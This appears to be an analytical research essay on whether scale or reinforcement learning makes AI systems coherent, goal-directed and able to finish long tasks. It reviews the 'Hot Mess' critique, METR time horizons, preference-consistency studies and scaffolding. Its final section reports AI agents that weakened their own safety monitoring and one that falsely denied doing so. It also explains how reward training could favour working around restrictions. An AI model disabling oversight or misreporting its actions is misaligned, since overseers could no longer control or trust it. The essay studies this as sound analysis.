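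*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. It also argues that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than from pursuing a different goal, so the networks provide little evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal.

The critique's main objection is to dividing variance by total error. An invented example shows the problem.

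| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Larger model | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.8 |

The larger model has a tenth of the error, and its answers vary less than half as much. But its error incoherence is four times as high, because its bias has fallen even more. A model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would have an error incoherence of 0.

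For a single pass-or-fail check, the problem is built into the measure. Let p be the share of attempts that pass, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1, so

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

and error incoherence equals p. If a model improves from passing 20% of the time to passing 80%, its error incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8, although its variance is 0.16 both times. The relation is looser across many checks, because some may be ones the model always fails. But a larger model could easily score as less coherent just because it succeeds more often.

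This can't easily explain the rise with longer reasoning, since models generally do worse on the questions that take longest. The finding on longer reasoning is therefore much firmer than any finding about size. The trend on easy questions may have a separate flaw, because the calculations depend on every official answer being right. If an easy question has a wrong official answer, a good model will fail it every time, which would make the best models' errors look unusually consistent.

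In reply to the critique, one of the paper's authors said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that consistency of errors between attempts was a better description. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" and says that the effect of model size depends on the experiment. It still predicts that advanced AI systems will tend to fail in ways that serve no stable goal. This goes beyond the evidence, because varied actions can serve one goal, as when a chess player changes openings from game to game but always wants to win.

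### Newer models on repeated tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks five times each. The models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some tasks required searching the web and working with files, and others involved dealing with simulated airline customers. The researchers scored the consistency of results on each task as

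(2p − 1)²,

where p is again the share of attempts that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04.

Over those two years, accuracy improved much more than reliability. The overall reliability score combined consistency, how well a model coped with changes such as rewording "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan", and how well it judged its chances of having succeeded. Consistency remained low even in the newest models, which tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

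Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts. But part of the difference could come from the formula. A model that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency, and if it improves until it succeeds four times out of five, its score drops to 0.36. A model that goes from never solving a task to always solving it has to be inconsistent for a while in between.

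### Preferences that fit together

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models had more consistent stated preferences. The study described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. It presented 23 models with many pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which one it preferred.

A model's preferences are inconsistent if they form a circle, for example if it prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets.

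The researchers also tried to give each outcome a single value, or utility, that would predict a model's choices. They assumed that a model's impression of an outcome's value varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that it chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models were also more likely to name their highest-ranked option when they answered in their own words, for instance when asked which painting they would save from a fire. The largest did so more than 60% of the time.

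Mazeika and colleagues mostly ordered the models by their score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, so "larger" is a loose description here. They found that preferences become more consistent as models become more capable, whether the added capability comes from more parameters, more data or different training.

Critics noticed that the order of the options sometimes affected a model's answer more than their content did. The researchers had asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always chose option A counted as indifferent. They argue that a person with no preference might also always pick the first option. That is reasonable, but a small model might choose A every time because it handles the format badly. Some of the apparent growth in preferences could then come from larger models being better at answering this kind of question.

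Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. This fits Gwern's idea that models can pick up goals from human writing, but a model might be able to produce a consistent ranking just by knowing what people usually prefer.

### Why both results can be true

The studies measure different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether larger models are more consistent. Mazeika's team tested whether a model's stated choices fit together. Hägele's team measured how much of a model's remaining error comes from inconsistency. In the invented example, the larger model's answers vary less than the smaller model's, but inconsistency accounts for four times as large a share of its error. The same model could therefore easily give more consistent preferences and less consistent errors.

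The tasks also differ in length, since a preference question needs only a one-letter answer and repairing software can take dozens of actions. A model that makes the same choice 99% of the time seems almost perfectly consistent on single questions, but over 100 independent choices, it would make its usual choice every time in only about 37% of attempts. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, which take less reasoning. The two studies therefore agree most where their tasks are most similar.

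A comment below the online critique makes a related distinction between how much a system can coordinate and how well it coordinates its parts. Google was probably more tightly organised when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can coordinate far more work now. A larger model could likewise be less tightly organised but able to coordinate more, which Sohl-Dickstein's formula for effectiveness allows.

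### Preferences that don't affect effort

Goal-directed action requires an animal's preferences to affect what it does, as well as to rank outcomes consistently. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models write better when the reward is something they say they prefer. They first asked seven recent models to choose between outcomes such as different policies, or saving the lives of different groups of people or animals. Each model's choices formed a stable ranking, which correctly predicted about 94% of the choices set aside for checking.

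The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the prize.

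| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high or low by the model | 51% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort, or none | 77% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 41% |

The 51% is too close to chance to count as an effect, and no model showed a clear effect on any of the four tasks. The experiment resembles a devaluation test, which the models in effect failed, because they put about as much effort into outcomes they ranked low as into those they ranked high.

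The models could write better when told to try harder, and they wrote worse for harmful causes, so the stated outcome had some effect. But training may have taught them to avoid helping with harm and otherwise to give every user much the same effort. They may also have doubted that an essay would save anyone's life. Preferences might still affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

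Model size had no obvious effect, since the result was the same for Qwen3.5 9B (9 billion parameters) as for much larger models such as DeepSeek V3.2. A more sensitive test could use Everitt's collapsing tower and offer a prize for finishing it, drawn from the top or bottom of the model's own ranking. If larger models kept rebuilding for the prizes they preferred and gave up sooner on the others, while smaller models showed no such difference, that would be much better evidence that wanting grows with size.

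## What made current AI systems act over long tasks

AI models can now complete very long tasks that people set them, though they may not try harder for the outcomes they say they prefer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's main measure uses a 50% success rate, so these models presumably complete such tasks about half the time. In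 August 2025, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Larger models may account for part of that growth. But developers also changed how they train models, let them reason in writing before they act, and built software around them.

### What a week-long task means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

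P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half.

The growth in time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive, and only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had measured human times. METR later warned that horizons above 16 hours were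 unreliable on that suite. The November update added longer tasks.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can usually check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the best benchmark horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is rough, since Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general capability index, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. But rough estimates alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, so the week-long figure probably applies only to well-defined tasks.

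### How scale can lengthen tasks without adding goals

A model could complete longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is pⁿ, and the length the model completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Chance of getting a step right | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
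|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a test score, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. The formula has no term for goals. If two models were told to repair the same program, the one that made a tenth as many errors would keep working usefully for ten times as long. It would look more determined, although a person gave both models their goal.

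Correcting mistakes has much the same effect as avoiding them. If a model notices and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance that a step causes lasting damage is

(1 − p)(1 − c).

With p at 0.99 and c at 0.9, that chance is 0.001. The model then lasts 693 steps instead of 69, though it errs just as often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes most of their growth to greater reliability and to better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

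METR's results show that completing long tasks takes more than reliability. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all turn out the same way on only about 3% of tasks. So GPT-5 must have lacked something it needed for the tasks it always failed, such as a particular skill, and being more reliable would not have been enough to complete them.

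Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty too. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also means that a minute of human work does not correspond to a fixed number of steps where an AI might fail.

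### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether larger models do better when they have nothing to plan. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no knowledge beyond the list and no plan beyond the sequence of words it was given.

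Researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first addition right almost every time, but larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. This is good evidence that greater size can let a model carry out longer tasks without improving its plans or giving it a new goal.

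Within 15 turns, even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total wrong more than half the time. A model that completes 15 turns without an error half the time averages about 95.5% accuracy per turn, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. The chance of an error must therefore have risen during the task, which contradicts the formula's assumption that steps are independent.

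Sinha and colleagues investigated the rise in errors by rewriting the models' earlier answers. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text alone causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

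Increasing model size solved only the problem of long text. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns were correct, but they still did worse when those turns contained errors. For these models, an early mistake does more damage than the formula accounts for, because it also makes later mistakes more likely.

### What written reasoning adds

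Sinha and colleagues also asked how many numbers a model could add in a single reply and still be right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | How it answered | Additions in one reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) | At once | 6 or fewer |
| Kimi K2 (1,026 billion parameters) | At once | 6 or fewer |
| DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3 | After written reasoning | More than 100 |
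| Gemini 2.5 Pro | After written reasoning | 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | After written reasoning | 432 |
| GPT-5 | After written reasoning | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the same size, but R1, the reasoning model, completes at least 16 times as many additions. Kimi K2 has about 50% more parameters than either and does no better than V3. Some of R1's advantage comes from writing out its steps, which also helps models without special training in reasoning. The rest probably comes from reinforcement learning, which taught R1 to use written reasoning well.

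Written reasoning also removed self-conditioning. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when all were correct. Kimi K2, a much larger model without this training, still became less accurate when its history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the Qwen3 models from continuing the text towards completing the task correctly. But the models' earlier reasoning was also deleted before each new turn, which may have helped them handle each turn independently.

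A newer comparison keeps the whole model fixed. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. With reasoning and tools, the same model's horizon is about a 40-hour working week, or 80 times half an hour. The ratio doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the two figures come from different tasks and METR's version of the model also had tools. Still, a model's size is a poor guide to how long a task it can complete unless we also know how it is allowed to work.

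Models have also improved quickly at working without written reasoning. The forecast accompanying that estimate, based on data up to April 2026, was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra was much better than earlier models at puzzles that require several steps in a row, so the number of steps a model can plan without writing them down is probably still growing. Written reasoning also has a drawback, since models' errors are less consistent when they reason for longer.

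### What training on finished tasks adds

Reinforcement learning can reward whole attempts, so a dull early step, such as reading software instructions, gains value if it leads to success later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. He objects to a proposal that developers track progress by pretraining loss, the penalty for predicting text badly, because this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

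That property makes the loss useful for comparing models whose pretraining was about equally good. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) presents the examples in Kaplan's article. The capability score is a general index. Each company measures loss on its own code, so the losses of Claude and GPT models cannot be compared.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
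| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had no such training. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It also scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining helped, only by less than the training in reasoning did. Equal loss does not guarantee equal size, however, and the index covers many abilities besides long tasks.

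The kinds of task that models got better at also point to reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Pretraining text contains plenty of philosophy, so if better text prediction were the main cause, one might expect judgement to have improved about as much as programming, although judgement could be harder to learn by any method.

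Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale did not cause a sudden jump in the length of tasks that models could complete. ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having thought that models might reach horizons of 8 hours by August 2025, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. The time it took for horizons to double did shorten, from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025. This is easier to reconcile with reinforcement learning speeding up progress than with the idea that training on outcomes suddenly turns a predictor into an agent.

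The success of reinforcement learning may also depend on pretraining. In a 20-step task with a reward only at the end, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, so it has almost no successes to learn from. At 90%, it succeeds in about one in eight. Better pretraining could raise a model from the first level to the second, and reinforcement learning could then improve it further. In that case, the result couldn't be meaningfully divided into a share from each.

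### Tools, memory and repeated turns

A language model by itself produces text and stops. METR therefore runs each model inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. The scaffold also keeps the original request and the record of earlier steps available to the model. METR tests scaffolds on a small set of tasks and chooses a suitable one for each model, so a published time horizon describes the model and its scaffold together.

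Tools can remove most of the steps where a model might make a mistake. If a model adds 1,000 numbers one at a time and gets each addition right with probability 0.999, it finishes without an error only 37% of the time. If it instead writes a short program to add them, it only has to get the program right, which it might do 95% of the time. The goal and the model's parameters are the same in both cases. The model still has to learn when to write a program and how to run it, which training on tasks could teach.

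Software can also control which parts of its history a model sees. When Sinha and colleagues removed the earlier turns from a model's input, self-conditioning weakened, although the parameters had not changed. On a real project, a model still needs a record of the repairs it has already tried, so the software has to keep the useful parts of the history and drop the rest.

The loop matters for agency because it lets a goal last longer than a single reply. Bengio and colleagues accepted a related point, that repeated questions could turn their non-agentic predictor into an agent. To measure how much the software contributes, researchers could run an older model such as GPT-4o in a current scaffold and a current model in one from 2024. If the older model gained little, its limits would come mainly from its training.

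### Better algorithms and more compute

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable at the time. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. At six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁶ operations would train a model with 500 billion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens. That is a very large amount of training, but the recent gains evidently came without each new model using far more compute.

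Outside estimates also find rapid algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. If efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations now achieves what would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ two years ago. These estimates leave out a lot, though, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the pace of improvement in training after pretraining among the big open problems.

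Kaplan's statement does not settle whether scale or training on outcomes made models act as agents, because "algorithmic progress" includes both more efficient pretraining and better reinforcement learning. An algorithm that reaches the same pretraining loss with a third of the compute substitutes for scale, and the resulting model still only predicts text. A better method of reinforcement learning, however, could change what the model tries to do.

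Compute also remains, in Kaplan's words, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers use it to test new methods, most of which presumably fail, and some methods may work well only in large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether algorithms would have improved as quickly if developers had built fewer data centres. If not, compute indirectly produced some of the progress that Kaplan credits to algorithms.

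In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives more credit to pretraining, arguing that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor on a lot of data. OpenAI's pretraining has recently improved about seven times as fast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that its loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

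If performance on long tasks depended mainly on pretraining, one might expect the other measures to have sped up as well. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general measures of capability showed no such speed-up. METR researchers tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use additional written output. A model might predict text much better and still gain little from thinking for longer. Nobody knows how many more hours of work a given fall in loss should allow, so the mismatch doesn't refute Pachocki, but it does suggest that better prediction doesn't automatically let models complete longer tasks.

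### Persisting too far

A system working on a long task has to get past obstacles, but it should stop at some of them. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News) reports that the company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

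Training on outcomes could produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent in training meets a restriction that blocks its task. Stopping to ask earns no reward, while working around the restriction succeeds one time in five and earns a reward of 1 when it succeeds. The workaround earns 0.2 on average, so training strengthens it even though it usually fails. To reverse this, the developer would have to notice the workaround and either penalise it or reward stopping.

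That is a possible cause, but OpenAI's two cases are not evidence that it was the actual one. The agents might have misread what the instructions allowed, or picked up the habit from human writing, in which people are often praised for finding a way around an obstacle. The false denial needs a separate explanation, because an agent can carry on with a task without misdescribing it afterwards.

A developer could test whether training produced the persistence by saving copies of one model before, during and after reinforcement learning. Each copy would get the same tasks in the same scaffold, with a harmless restriction in the way and a clear chance to stop and ask. The copies would have the same number of parameters, so size could not explain any difference between them. If working around the restriction became more common as training went on, and rarer in a copy rewarded for stopping, the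 persistence would largely come from what the developer had rewarded. The early copies would have to be skilled enough to find the workaround, because failing to get past a restriction may look like respecting it.
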